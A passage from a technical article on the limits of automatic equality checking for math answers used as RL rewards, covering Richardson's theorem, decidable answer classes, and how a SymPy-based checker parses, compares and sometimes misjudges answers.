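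If R is a plain number such as 1/2, a developer could have the checker reject every answer that contains a variable. It would then reject the right answer sin² x + cos² x − 1/2, but few people would mind. The checker would then only have to compare numbers, and the argument does not apply to that task. Collins and colleagues note that nobody knows whether equality is decidable for numbers written with arithmetic, exponentials and trigonometric functions.

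### How large the failing expression is

A checker can also limit the length of the answers it reads. That leaves finitely many expressions, so a table could in principle list the correct verdict for each, though nobody could compile it in practice. If the limit were high enough to admit E_Z, the table would also contain a verdict that ZFC cannot prove, so the length of such expressions matters.

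Their length depends mainly on the polynomial p at the start of Richardson's proof. In *Universal diophantine equation*, Jones (1982) studied polynomials that work for every listable set, with only a few parameters changing between sets. Before Matiyasevich's proof, the logician Georg Kreisel thought it implausible that a fixed number of unknowns and a fixed degree could be enough for every listable set.

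A universal polynomial can have few unknowns or a low degree, but in the known constructions it does not have both. Friedman (1998), in *Diophantine equations*, quotes Jones's figures for unknowns that range over the natural numbers, among them:

| Unknowns | Degree | Most terms possible when multiplied out |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.6 × 10⁴⁵ | about 2 × 10⁴⁰¹ |
| 26 | 24 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 58 | 4 | 557,845 |

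The last column is the number of different products of the unknowns that the degree allows.

The unknowns in Richardson's proof range over all integers, including negative ones, which makes the polynomial larger. Bayer, David and colleagues (2025) prove in *Diophantine Equations over Z* that 11 integer unknowns are enough, with a degree of about 1.68 × 10⁶³. An earlier paper from the project, *A Formal Proof of Complexity Bounds on Diophantine Equations* (2025), gave 1.16 × 10⁶³. Bayer and colleagues report that the earlier numbers were wrong because the computer-checked part of the proof did not yet cover the degree calculation.

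With 11 unknowns, the folding step uses x sin x, x sin x³ and so on up to x sin x²¹, which causes no difficulty. But the degree is so high that no computer could evaluate the expression directly, even at small values of x. Just raising 2 to the power 1.68 × 10⁶³ gives a number with about 5 × 10⁶² digits.

Starting from 58 unknowns and degree 4 gives a more manageable polynomial. Every natural number has the form a² + b² + c² + c for some integers a, b and c, so replacing each unknown with three integer unknowns gives 174 unknowns and degree 8. We also don't have to multiply the polynomial out. Jones's equation needs at most 100 arithmetic operations, according to *On Variable-Bounded Non-Linear Expansions of Presburger Arithmetic* (2026).

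A formula with 100 operations has about 100 places for an unknown or a number. After the replacement and the folding, each unknown takes up about 60 characters, so p takes about 6,000. The full expression also contains the polynomial G, the 174 sine terms and a second copy of everything for the absolute value, so by a rough count it has tens of thousands of characters.

This count leaves out the size of the numbers in the expression, which may be by far the largest part. One of them encodes the program M, which contains the checker's entire code. If the checker and its libraries come to 10 million characters, this number has about 24 million digits. Other numbers have to specify the listable set, here the set of programs that stop. In *Diophantine polynomials*, part of a mailing-list discussion of equations that ZFC cannot settle, Davis (1998) pointed out that Jones has a universal system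 of equations that fits on a quarter of a page, with an exponent of 5⁶⁰. He added that one must still substitute "some enormous integers" into it. Friedman knew of no bound showing that the coefficients could be written with fewer digits than there are electrons in the universe.

The count is also correct only if the formula uses each intermediate result once. A calculation with 100 operations may reuse results, which a single written formula would have to write out in full each time.

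However, these figures describe only the expressions that people know how to construct. Every checker of a given kind might also fail on much shorter ones. For Hilbert's tenth problem, Bayer and colleagues note that equations with one unknown, and those of degree two with any number of unknowns, are decidable. Nobody has settled the wide range of cases between these and the universal equations. So the size of E_M does not show that short answers are safe to compare.

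### Possible designs

A developer has to give up soundness, completeness or the guarantee of a verdict. The table shows what happens for expressions in Richardson's class.

| Design | Equivalent answers | Non-equivalent answers | Always stops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only after proving equality (sound) | Accepts some, rejects the rest | Rejects all | Yes |
| Reject only after proving a difference (complete) | Accepts all | Rejects some, accepts the rest | Yes |
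| Return "unknown" if there is no proof either way | Accepts some, "unknown" for the rest | Rejects some, "unknown" for the rest | Yes |
| Search for a difference without a time limit | Never gives a verdict | Rejects all | No |
| Decide by an unproved rule of thumb | May reject some | May accept some | Yes |

A sound checker that always stops must reject E_M, because accepting it would mean accepting a wrong answer. M therefore runs forever, and E_M is identically zero. Anyone who knows that the checker is sound thus knows that E_M = 0, although the checker rejects it. A complete checker must accept its own E_M, so M stops and E_M is not identically zero. We could confirm this error by running M until it stops.

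The third design has to return "unknown" for some equivalent pairs and some non-equivalent pairs. If it did so only for equivalent pairs, reading "unknown" as "equal" would give a correct verdict for every pair, which is impossible. The same argument rules out a checker that returns "unknown" only for non-equivalent pairs. More computing time can reduce the number of unknowns, but some will always remain.

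Johansson's Calcium library uses the third design for numbers. To test whether a number z is zero, it keeps a list of known algebraic relations between the constants in z, such as (√2)² = 2. If these relations reduce z to 0, the test returns True. If the library can certify that the list is complete and z does not reduce to 0, it returns False. Otherwise it calculates an interval that contains z and returns False if the interval excludes 0. If the interval includes 0, it looks for new relations, proves those it can, and tries again with more digits. The paper suggests starting at 64 binary digits and doubling up to 4,096, after which the test returns Unknown. Without an upper limit, the test would always stop for a nonzero z, but for z = 0 it would stop only if it eventually found the right relations.

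A similar trade-off applies to systems that translate mathematical texts into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that a system that never mistranslates must sometimes give no translation.

### Turning "unknown" into a reward

A 0-or-1 reward has no value for "unknown", so that verdict must be scored as 0, which gives the sound design, or as 1, which gives the complete design. Either way, the combined program always stops with a verdict of 0 or 1, so by the theorem it is wrong about some expression. The original checker must have returned "unknown" for that expression, because all its other verdicts are correct.

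Programmers face the same choice whenever a three-valued result has to control an ordinary if-statement. In Ariadne, the function "definitely" turns an indeterminate result into false, and "possibly" turns it into true. With a third function, "decide", the result for an indeterminate case depends on the implementation, so a developer who uses it may not know which kind of error the program will make.

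If a checker returns "unknown" for both a right and a wrong answer to the same question, training pushes both in the same direction, whether the developer scores "unknown" as 0 or 1. Suppose that, in a group of 16 outputs for one question, the checker accepts three right answers, rejects 11 wrong ones and returns "unknown" for one right answer and one wrong one. The group-relative formula gives both "unknown" outputs an advantage of about −0.48 if they are scored 0, and about +1.48 if they are scored 1.

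The developer could avoid this by removing the two outputs from the group before calculating the average. Training would then make neither output more or less likely, and the other 14 would get the correct advantages. But not every output would get a 0-or-1 reward, and the policy would still learn nothing from the right answer that the checker could not confirm.

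## Kinds of answer whose equality can be decided

Richardson's theorem covers a broad class of expressions, but most answers to mathematics problems fall into much narrower classes. For many of these, a program can always decide correctly whether two expressions are equal. The methods get slower as the class gets broader, and they depend on an unproved conjecture once expressions can combine exponentials and logarithms freely.

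### Fractions and polynomials

Two fractions a/b and c/d are equal exactly when ad = bc. Yap (2006), in *Is It Really Zero?*, an introduction to zero testing, asks whether 150,111,101,515/450,300,034,545 equals 1/3. Three times the numerator is 450,333,304,545, which differs from the denominator, so the two fractions are not equal. Integers, percentages and finite or repeating decimals can all be written as fractions, so the same test covers them.

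Polynomials have a normal form. The program multiplies out all brackets, adds up the terms with the same powers and writes what is left in a fixed order. To compare (x + y)² − (x − y)² with 4xy, it expands the difference to

$$x^2 + 2xy + y^2 - x^2 + 2xy - y^2 - 4xy$$

where everything cancels, so the two are equivalent. The difference between (x + 1)³ and x³ + 1 expands to 3x² + 3x, so those two are not. The method is reliable because a nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots. A polynomial that is zero everywhere must therefore have only zero coefficients, and this remains true with several variables.

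Expanding polynomials can take a lot of computation. The product (x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂)⋯(x₃₀ + y₃₀) fits on a few lines but has more than a billion terms when multiplied out. Evaluating both polynomials at random points avoids the expansion, with a small risk of error.

A rational function is one polynomial divided by another. To compare p/q with r/s, the program expands ps − qr and checks whether the result is 0. This test treats (x² − 1)/(x − 1) and x + 1 as equal, although the first has no value at x = 1. The developer has to decide whether one missing point makes an answer wrong.

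### Sines and cosines of one angle

Many trigonometric identities reduce to polynomials too. Suppose an expression combines rational numbers with sines and cosines of x, 2x, 3x and so on, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The addition formulas turn it into a polynomial in s = sin x and c = cos x. Replacing c² with 1 − s² wherever it occurs then leaves

$$p(s) + c\,q(s)$$

where p and q are polynomials in s alone. For example, cos 3x and 4cos³x − 3cos x both become c(1 − 4s²).

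The expression is zero for every x exactly when all the coefficients of p and q are zero. Replacing x with π − x keeps the sine and reverses the sign of the cosine, so if p(s) + c q(s) is always zero, then p(s) − c q(s) is too. Adding the two shows that p(s) = 0 for every s between −1 and 1, and only the zero polynomial has infinitely many roots. Then c q(s) is always zero, so q(s) = 0 wherever c is nonzero, and q must also be the zero polynomial.

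This doesn't conflict with Richardson's theorem, because x occurs only inside the sines and cosines, and the class has no absolute value.

### Roots

An algebraic number is a root of some nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients. All numbers written with integers, arithmetic and roots are algebraic. The sines and cosines of rational multiples of π are also algebraic, such as cos 36° = (1 + √5)/4, so this class includes many answers that look trigonometric.

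A person might check whether √(3 + 2√2) equals 1 + √2 by squaring both, but a program needs a method that doesn't depend on finding the right trick for each problem. It can describe each number by a polynomial that has the number as a root and an interval with rational endpoints that contains that root and no other.

Call the first number α. Then α² − 3 = 2√2, and squaring again gives α⁴ − 6α² + 1 = 0. This polynomial factors:

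$$x^4 - 6x^2 + 1 = (x^2 - 2x - 1)(x^2 + 2x - 1)$$

Since 3 + 2√2 lies between 5 and 6, α lies between 2 and 3. The second factor is positive throughout that interval, so α must be a root of the first. The first factor has no rational roots and cannot be split further, so it is the minimal polynomial of α, the simplest one with α as a root.

The second number, β, satisfies (β − 1)² = 2, which gives β² − 2β − 1 = 0. It therefore has the same minimal polynomial as α, and it also lies between 2 and 3. The polynomial has only one root in that interval, so α = β. The interval is necessary because 1 − √2, which is about −0.41, has the same minimal polynomial.

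The method also covers numbers that no formula with radicals can express, such as the real root of x⁵ − x − 1. But the polynomials can become very large. The minimal polynomial of the sum of the square roots of the first ten primes, for example, has degree 1,024. Yap calls such purely algebraic methods impractical and recommends combining a little algebra with numerical calculation.

The combination works because a nonzero algebraic number cannot be arbitrarily close to 0. Take a − b√2 with integers a and b that are not both zero. Multiplying it by a + b√2 gives a² − 2b², a nonzero integer, so the product is at least 1 in absolute value. Hence

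$$|a - b\sqrt2| \ge \frac{1}{|a| + |b|\sqrt2}$$

For 17 − 12√2 the bound is about 0.029. If a calculation with error below 0.01 gives a result below 0.01, the exact value must be 0.

Similar bounds, called zero bounds, exist for every algebraic expression, and a program can compute them. For √2 + √3 − √(5 + 2√6), Yap calculates that 71 binary digits, or about 21 decimal digits, are enough to prove the value is exactly 0. Some comparisons need more digits. In an example from the mathematician Ron Graham, two sums, each of nine square roots of whole numbers just above a million, differ by less than 10⁻³⁶.

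### Statements about real numbers

Some answers are curves or ranges of values rather than numbers or functions. The equations x² + y²/4 = 1 and 4x² + y² = 4 describe the same ellipse, even though subtracting one from the other doesn't give 0 = 0. Similarly, x² < 4 and −2 < x < 2 describe the same range.

Tarski's procedure handles all of these. It decides whether a statement about real numbers is true, provided the statement is built from polynomials with rational coefficients, equals and less-than signs, "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". To compare the two ellipses, a checker would use the procedure to decide whether, for every x and y, the first equation holds exactly when the second does.

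The procedure removes the phrases "for every" and "there is" one at a time, replacing each with a condition on the remaining variables. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0. When no variables are left, the program only has to compare numbers.

Absolute values and square roots of polynomials can also be handled this way, because polynomial equations and inequalities can define them. For example, |x| is the number y with y ≥ 0 and y² = x². So a program can verify that |x − 1| + |x + 1| = 2 whenever x lies between −1 and 1. Tarski's original procedure was too slow for practical use. Later ones are much faster, but their running time still grows steeply with the number of variables.

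### π, e and logarithms

A number is transcendental if it is not algebraic. As Yap recounts, Charles Hermite proved in 1873 that e is transcendental, and Ferdinand Lindemann did the same for π in 1882.

This lets a checker treat π like a variable. If an expression combines π with algebraic numbers by addition, subtraction and multiplication, the checker can expand it as a polynomial in π, and it equals 0 exactly when every coefficient is 0. Areas and volumes such as 4π/3 + 2√3 are therefore easy to compare. The same method works for e on its own, but not for e and π together. Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues point out in their survey *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture* that nobody has ruled out a polynomial relation between the two.

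A theorem that Alan Baker proved in 1966 lets a checker decide whether sums of logarithms are equal. The checker factors the numbers inside the logarithms, so that ln 12 becomes 2 ln 2 + ln 3. By Baker's theorem, a sum of logarithms of different primes with algebraic coefficients, plus an algebraic constant, is 0 only if the constant and all the coefficients are 0. The theorem does not cover products such as ln 2 · ln 3.

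### The constant problem

Weisstein's MathWorld entry *Constant Problem* defines the problem as deciding whether an expression made of known constants equals 0, and describes it as very difficult and unsolved. The entry adds that sine makes the problem undecidable. That is true for functions of a variable, since Richardson's proof uses x to run through all the candidate solutions of an equation in whole numbers. A number such as sin 1 + e² has no variable, so the proof does not apply to it, and whether a program can decide equality for such numbers is still unknown.

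Poonen shows how little anyone can prove here. Can a program decide for which rational numbers r, s and t the equation

$$e^{e^r} + e^s + t = 0$$

holds? Take r = s = 1. The first two terms add up to about 17.8725, so for almost any t a short calculation shows that the total isn't 0. The calculation would run forever only if t were exactly −(e^e + e), and for that e^e + e would have to be rational. It would be an astonishing accident, but no known theorem excludes accidents of this kind in general.

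Schanuel's conjecture, from the 1960s, would exclude them. Let z₁, …, zₙ be complex numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that no sum c₁z₁ + … + cₙzₙ with rational coefficients is 0 unless all the coefficients are. The conjecture states that among the 2n numbers

$$z_1, \dots, z_n,\; e^{z_1}, \dots, e^{z_n}$$

at least n are algebraically independent, so that no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients vanishes at them.

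With z₁ = 1 and z₂ = e, the list is 1, e, e, e^e. Since 1 is algebraic, the independent pair must be e and e^e, so e^e + e cannot be rational. With z₁ = 1 and z₂ = iπ, the list is 1, iπ, e, −1, and by the same reasoning no polynomial relates e and π.

The conjecture was still open in November 2026. D'Aquino and Eterović had to assume it in *Revisiting the Conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (2026) to prove a theorem about the common zeros of two functions built from polynomials and exponentials. In the same month, Litt wrote in *Irrationality and Differential Equations* (2026) that even very elementary questions about transcendental numbers seem far from being answered.

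### Richardson's test for numbers

Richardson spent much of the following three decades developing tests for whether a number is zero. Karimov and colleagues describe one for expressions built from rational numbers using arithmetic, roots, exponentials and logarithms. It also covers trigonometric functions, which can be written using complex exponentials, as in sin x = (e^(ix) − e^(−ix))/(2i).

The test runs two searches side by side. One computes the value to more and more digits and stops if it can exclude 0. The other tries to remove the exponentials and logarithms one by one, using relations between them, until only algebra remains.

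For example, log₄ 2 − 1/2 is ln 2/ln 4 − 1/2. The second search looks for an integer combination of ln 2 and ln 4 that equals 0, and finds 2 ln 2 − ln 4, which seems to be 0. Digits alone cannot prove this, but e^(2 ln 2 − ln 4) = 2²/4 = 1, so the combination must be a whole multiple of 2πi. Its absolute value is also less than 1, so it is exactly 0. The program can now replace ln 4 with 2 ln 2, which gives y/(2y) − 1/2 with y = ln 2. This is 0 for every nonzero y, so log₄ 2 = 1/2.

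Methods for finding candidate integer relations are well studied. According to Weisstein, the Ferguson–Forcade algorithm takes a list of real numbers and either finds such a relation between them or establishes bounds within which none exists.

Every verdict this test gives is correct, whether or not Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture only guarantees that one of the two searches eventually stops. A number on which both ran forever would disprove the conjecture. So if a checker that implements the whole test fails to decide a number, the cause is almost certainly its time limit. The time limit still matters because the conjecture doesn't bound how long the test will take.

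### Exponentials with a variable

In 1996 Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed that, if Schanuel's conjecture is true, a program can decide every statement of Tarski's kind even when it also contains the real exponential function, for instance "eˣ ≥ 1 + x for every x". The statements can also contain logarithms, since y = ln x means eʸ = x.

Macintyre and Wilkie also identified exactly what a proof without Schanuel's conjecture would need. Suppose some equations with polynomials and exponentials determine a point, and another expression of this kind is nonzero there. Its distance from 0 at that point always has a positive lower bound. If a program could always compute such a bound, it would have a zero bound like the ones for algebraic numbers. Karimov and colleagues explain that the statements are decidable exactly when a program can compute this bound from the equations.

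This extension can't include the sine function, because sine can be used to single out the integers, as in the proof of Richardson's theorem. Complex exponentials can be used the same way, because e^z = 1 exactly when z is an integer multiple of 2πi. Poonen cites a theorem of A. Adler that no program can decide whether a finite list of functions built with complex exponentials has a common zero.

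### Where undecidability returns

Tarski's procedure can decide equality for expressions containing absolute values of polynomials. But combining absolute values with sines and a free variable gives the functions |F_a| − F_a from the proof of Richardson's theorem, and no algorithm can decide which of these are identically zero.

A number can also hide a variable. Let σ be the switch used earlier for integrals, which is 0 for negative inputs and rises to 1, and consider

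$$I_a = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{\sigma(-F_a(x))}{1+x^2}\,dx$$

The integrand is never negative and never exceeds 1/(1 + x²), so I_a is between 0 and π. If program a runs forever, the switch is off everywhere and I_a = 0. If program a stops, the switch is fully on throughout some interval and I_a is positive. No program can decide which case holds for every a.

A program can still compute I_a to any number of digits, because cutting the integral off at −N and N changes it by at most 2/N. As Johansson notes, no general test can decide whether two real numbers are equal, even when a program can compute the digits of both.

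Equality is also undecidable for infinite sums, even when their terms use only whole-number arithmetic. For each polynomial equation, *Undecidability, Chaos and Universality in Arithmetic Terms* constructs an arithmetic term t(n) that is 0 for some natural number n exactly when the equation has a solution in natural numbers. Subtracting t(n) from 1, and replacing any negative result with 0, gives a term u(n) that is 1 where t(n) = 0 and 0 everywhere else. The sum of u(n)/2ⁿ over all n is therefore 0 exactly when the equation has no solution. No program can decide this for every polynomial equation, so none can decide in general whether such a sum is 0.

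Answers to counting problems often use the same operations. When n people split into two groups, at most ⌊n²/4⌋ pairs have one member in each group, where the brackets mean rounding down. Someone else might write this maximum as (2n² − 1 + (−1)ⁿ)/8. Checking even and odd n separately proves that the two are equal, but no such method works for all arithmetic terms.

Formulas in n that don't involve rounding are often easy to compare. Suppose the difference of two answers is a sum of polynomials in n multiplied by powers with fixed bases, such as n·2ⁿ + 3ⁿ − 5. It then satisfies a linear recurrence, a rule that computes each value from the previous k values, for a fixed k. If k values in a row are 0, all later ones are 0 too, so the program only has to check the first k. Deciding whether such a formula is 0 for at least one n is much harder, and Poonen lists that problem as open.

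### The answers in training sets

*Conic10K* (2023), a dataset of problems about ellipses, parabolas and other conic sections, sorts its answers into single numbers, compound numbers such as √5 − 1, equations, coordinates, intervals or sets, and text. All except the text answers belong to the algebraic part of the scale. The table shows where these and other common types fall on that scale.

| Answer | Example | Can a program decide equality? |
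|---|---|---|
| Integer or fraction | 204, 1/3 | Yes, by cross-multiplying |
| Number with roots | √5 − 1 | Yes, with a minimal polynomial or zero bound |
| Point or finite set | (−√2, 0), {0, 1} | Yes, entry by entry, ignoring order in sets |
| Curve, interval or inequality | x² + y²/4 = 1 | Yes, by Tarski's procedure |
| Polynomial or rational function | 2/(x² − 1) | Yes, by expanding |
| Number with π, or a sum of logarithms | 4π/3, ln 12 | Yes |
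| Number mixing exponentials, logarithms and π | e^π + ln 2 · ln 3 | Yes, if Schanuel's conjecture is true |
| Real function with exponentials but no sine | x eˣ | Yes, if Schanuel's conjecture is true |
| Function with sine and absolute value | \|sin x\| + x | Not for the whole class |
| Unevaluated integral or infinite sum | I_a | Not for the whole class |
| Formula in n with powers and rounding | ⌊2ⁿ/3⌋ | Not for the whole class |

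Most of the answers in the last three rows arise only if the developer allows them. When a problem asks for the value of an integral, the integral itself is equivalent to the reference answer, so a policy could answer by copying it from the problem. A developer who wants a number has to exclude such answers by their form, which also removes the undecidable comparisons.

### Converting answers to integers

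*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source system for reinforcement learning with language models, goes further and keeps only integer answers. Its developers collected problems from the web and from competition sites, but the answers came in too many formats to parse reliably with rules. They took the idea of using integers from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, they had a language model rewrite the question to ask for a + b + c. The resulting set has about 17,000 problems.

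Comparing integers takes no algebra, so once an answer is converted to an integer, neither the theorem nor the strength of the simplifier matters. But the rewritten question must have only one correct integer answer. Suppose the original answer is (1 + √5)/2, and the rewritten question asks for a + b + c when that answer is written as (a + √b)/c with integers a, b and c. The original form gives 1 + 5 + 2 = 8, but the same number equals (2 + √20)/4, which gives 2 + 20 + 4 = 26. Unless the question asks for the smallest possible c, 26 is also correct, but the checker rejects it.

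The sum also discards information, so a policy that wrongly arrives at (3 + √3)/2 still gets 8 and earns the full reward. The checker is still sound, because 8 is the right answer to the new question, but it misses a mistake it would have caught with the original question. An integer is also easier to guess than an expression with roots.

Developers can avoid rewriting by selecting only problems whose answers are already integers, but this excludes many problems. *ReDiPPO* (2026), a paper on training methods, uses the 40,188 problems in DeepMath-103K that have integer answers, about 39% of the dataset.

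Checkers can also misread integer answers. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026), a study of training small models to imitate larger ones, describes DAPO's official checker, which takes the last 300 characters of an output, finds the last "Answer:", and compares what follows with the reference after some clean-up. Models of the Qwen3 family often put the number in a box inside a displayed formula, sometimes on the next line, and the checker misread it. When the researchers added a second parser for these layouts and left the comparison unchanged, the larger model's score rose from 6.28% to 24.34%. The original checker had therefore been rejecting about three quarters of the right answers because of their layout.

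A less drastic restriction would allow short closed forms, such as expressions with integers, roots and π. Equality is decidable for all of them without assuming any unproven conjecture, and (1 + √5)/2 could remain the answer to its original question. The checker would have to parse these expressions correctly and apply a method that is complete for them, such as one based on minimal polynomials or zero bounds, and a general simplifier may do neither.

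## How a SymPy-based checker compares two answers

The checkers that developers share and reuse try a series of comparisons, starting with those that take little computation, and accept the answer as soon as one succeeds. They don't first work out what kind of expression the answer is and choose a complete method for that kind.

One widely copied checker is in the evaluation code that Alibaba's Qwen team released in September 2024 with Qwen2.5-Math, a family of language models. According to inclusionAI's *Evaluate*, the AI lab adapted this code for AReaL, its reinforcement learning system. inclusionAI also uses the accompanying parser to calculate rewards for mathematics. Another training system, Trinity-RFT, has a simplified version of the code, documented in agentscope-ai's *trinity.common.rewards.qwen25_eval module*. According to comments at the top of inclusionAI's copy, the logic came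 from the release of the MATH dataset of competition problems and from code by Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepSeek. An error in one copy may therefore exist in many others.

One of the test pairs at the end of the file is sec²y and tan²y + 1. Dividing sin²y + cos²y = 1 by cos²y shows that they are equal wherever they are defined. Suppose tan²y + 1 is the reference answer and the policy's answer is sec²y.

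### Extracting the answer

The checker first extracts the final answer from the policy's output. Most models write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and training prompts usually ask for the final answer in a box. If the output ends with `\boxed{\sec^2(y)}`, for example, this step should return `\sec^2(y)`.

A program that extracts a boxed answer by stopping at the first closing brace gets `\frac{1` from `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide for developers who build training environments, recommends counting opening and closing braces instead, and taking the last box so that an intermediate result isn't mistaken for the final answer.

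If a response has no boxed answer, the developer has to decide where else the program should look for one. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) accepts an answer that follows the phrase "the final answer is". It doesn't fall back on the last number in the text, because that number could come from the reasoning and match the reference by chance, and the policy would get credit for an answer it never gave.

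The program then usually cleans up both answers, for instance by removing units, degree signs and spacing commands. It starts the comparison with two strings.

### Comparing text and plain numbers

The inclusionAI version first compares the two strings, ignoring case. If they differ, it checks whether the reference is a multiple-choice letter and whether both answers are plain numbers. It then removes all round and curly brackets and compares the strings again, and it compares coordinates and intervals entry by entry. None of these comparisons matches `\sec^2(y)` with `\tan^2(y)+1`, so the checker continues to its next step.

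Each comparison allows some harmless difference in how an answer is written. These cases, worked out from the code, show that each can also accept a wrong answer.

| Comparison | Reference | Wrong answer accepted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, ignoring capitals | π(R² − r²) | π(r² − R²) | Both become π(r² − r²) |
| Multiple-choice letter | C | B or C | The code keeps the last letter it finds |
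| Plain numbers | 3 | 300 | The code also tries 100 times the reference, and a hundredth of it |
| Plain numbers | 12 | 1,2 | The code deletes commas |
| Text without brackets | 2x + 1 | 2(x + 1) | Both become 2x+1 |
| Text without brackets | 1/12 | 11/2 | Both become `\frac112` |
| Entry by entry | (0, 1) | [0, 1] | The code drops the outer brackets |

The rule about factors of 100 allows for a missing percent sign, but it applies to every numerical question, even those unrelated to percentages. The error with 1/12 occurs because LaTeX writes the two fractions as `\frac{1}{12}` and `\frac{11}{2}`, where only the braces show where the numerator ends.

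Deleting commas can also make the code reject a correct answer. If an equation has the solutions 1 and 2, the reference may be "1,2" and the policy may write "2,1". The code reads these as the numbers 12 and 21 and rejects the answer without trying the later comparisons.

Richardson's theorem does not explain any of these errors. Equality is decidable for every pair in the table, and a person would see most of the differences immediately.

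### Turning LaTeX into an expression

If the text comparisons fail, the program converts both strings into SymPy expressions. SymPy stores an expression as a tree. The tree for sec²y has a power at the top, with sec y and 2 below it. The tree for tan²y + 1 has a sum at the top, with 1 and the power tan²y below it.

The grader has three parsers: SymPy's own LaTeX parser, SymPy's parser for Python notation, and the separate library latex2sympy. It uses the first one that returns a result. If all three fail, it continues with the original string.

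LaTeX describes how a formula looks, so a parser has to infer some of its meaning. In a(b + 1), a may be a multiplier or the name of a function. SymPy's developers label their LaTeX parser experimental and warn that its behaviour may change. Answers in Python notation can also be misread, because ^ marks a power in LaTeX but means the logical operation "exclusive or" in Python.

A failed parser is easy to overlook because the code catches every error, including the one Python raises when a library the parser needs is missing, and goes on to the next parser. A machine without that library can run a weaker checker for a whole training run without any warning.

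Some of the file's test pairs are near misses, such as x + 1 against x + 2n + 1, and (1 + √5)/2 against 2. They look like cases a developer would try after the checker wrongly accepted an answer. But the file doesn't record the expected verdicts, and all but one of the tests are commented out, so running it would not reveal most errors of this kind.

Parsing also poses a security risk because SymPy's parser for Python notation turns text into code and runs it. A checker should therefore handle untrusted answers in an isolated process.

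### Comparing the trees

The double equals sign in SymPy checks whether two expressions have the same tree. SymPy automatically rewrites expressions as it builds them. For example, it puts the terms of a sum in a fixed order, so x + y and y + x have the same tree and compare as equal. But SymPy's *How It Works* explains that this automatic step performs only operations that need little computation, so its result may not be the simplest form.

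For sec²y and tan²y + 1, the comparison returns False because the first expression's tree is a power and the second's is a sum. If the parser has read both answers correctly, this comparison rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects most correct answers written in an unusual form.

### Simplifying the difference

Next, the grader calls SymPy's equals method, which tests the two expressions numerically at random points. If this doesn't return True, the grader subtracts one expression from the other, calls simplify and checks whether the result is 0.

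For the running example, two trigonometric rules are enough:

$$\sec^2 y - \tan^2 y - 1 = \frac{1 - \sin^2 y - \cos^2 y}{\cos^2 y} = 0$$

The first step writes the secant and tangent in terms of sine and cosine. The second uses sin²y + cos²y = 1. The difference is 0, so the checker accepts sec²y.

However, simplify is a collection of rewriting methods rather than a procedure for reaching 0. SymPy tries these methods, such as those for fractions, powers and trigonometric functions, in an order that its developers chose by experience, and it prefers forms with fewer operations. If the final form has more than 1.7 times as many operations as the original, simplify returns the original.

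A search that prefers short expressions can miss a proof. Suppose applying two rules in succession would reduce the difference between two answers to 0, but the first rule makes it longer. If the program discards the longer form before trying the second rule, it never reaches 0. The order of the rules matters for the same reason.

SymPy's documentation for `simplify` warns that "simplification" has no precise definition and that the function's strategies may change in future versions. It advises programmers whose algorithms depend on simplification to work out which operation they need and call that function directly. Using `simplify` to check every answer goes against this advice. More specific functions often have guarantees. According to the tutorial for Diofant, a library derived from SymPy, its function for factoring polynomials with rational coefficients always finds the irreducible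 factors, whereas `simplify` applies nearly all the available rules in a heuristic order.

The *Gotchas* page of SymPy's tutorial warns that simplifying the difference between two expressions is "not infallible" and links to an article on Richardson's theorem. But it adds that the method works quite well for most common expressions.

The theorem guarantees that simplify will miss some identities, but it would not explain a failure on sec²y − tan²y − 1. Multiplying this expression by cos²y leaves a polynomial in the sine and cosine of a single angle, and equality is decidable for such polynomials. If simplify failed here, the cause would be a missing rule or rules applied in an unhelpful order.

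The checker also treats any result from simplify other than 0 as a failed comparison, whether or not it proves that the answers differ. In the tutorial's example, the difference between (x + 1)² and x² − 2x + 1 simplifies to 4x, which proves that the two are not equivalent. But when simplify returns a long expression that it couldn't reduce, the answers may still be equivalent.

### What x stands for

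Whether √(x²) equals x depends on which values x can take, and the parser sets this before the comparison begins. SymPy's LaTeX parser turns the letter x into a symbol with no stated properties. According to SymPy's *Assumptions*, SymPy treats such a symbol roughly as an arbitrary complex number and applies a rule only if it holds for every value. It therefore leaves √(x²) unchanged. If a programmer declares x positive, SymPy automatically simplifies √(x²) to x.

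Suppose that the reference is √(x²). The table shows which answers are right, depending on the problem.

| Values of x in the problem | Is x right? | Is \|x\| right? |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | Yes | Yes |
| All real numbers | No | Yes |
| All complex numbers | No | No |

A checker that makes no assumptions about x uses the last row for every problem. It rejects |x| even when the problem says x is real, because |x| and √(x²) differ at x = i, where |i| = 1 but √(i²) = √(−1) = i. Declaring all symbols positive would fix the first row, but the checker would then wrongly accept x in problems about all real numbers. No single setting is right for every problem, because the right assumption depends on the wording of the question, which the checker never receives.

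The same difficulty affects formulas whose variable is an integer. The expressions cos(nπ) and (−1)ⁿ, both common in answers about Fourier series, are equal for every integer n, but at n = 1/2 the first is 0 and the second is i. SymPy replaces sin(nπ) with 0 only if the programmer has declared n to be an integer.

Roots and logarithms bring in another convention. Every nonzero complex number has two square roots, three cube roots and infinitely many logarithms, so a computer algebra system has to choose one value in each case. The usual choice, the principal value, jumps when a number crosses the negative real axis. This line is called a branch cut. To see the effect on a familiar rule, take a = b = −1:

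$$\ln(ab) = \ln 1 = 0, \qquad \ln a + \ln b = 2\pi i$$

The identity ln(ab) = ln(a) + ln(b) holds for positive a and b. SymPy does not expand ln(ab) unless the assumptions on a and b justify it or the programmer forces the expansion.

Branch cuts can affect plain numbers too. In school mathematics, ∛(−8) is −2, but the principal cube root is 1 + i√3, which also solves z³ = −8. A checker that uses principal values therefore rejects ∛(−8) when the reference is −2.

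Different parsers may also make different assumptions about symbols. The documentation of *latex2sympy2-extended 1.11.0* describes a setting that programmers change when they need complex numbers. SymPy treats two symbols with the same name but different assumptions as different symbols. If one parser creates a real x from the reference and another creates an x with no assumptions from the policy's answer, the difference x − x doesn't cancel.

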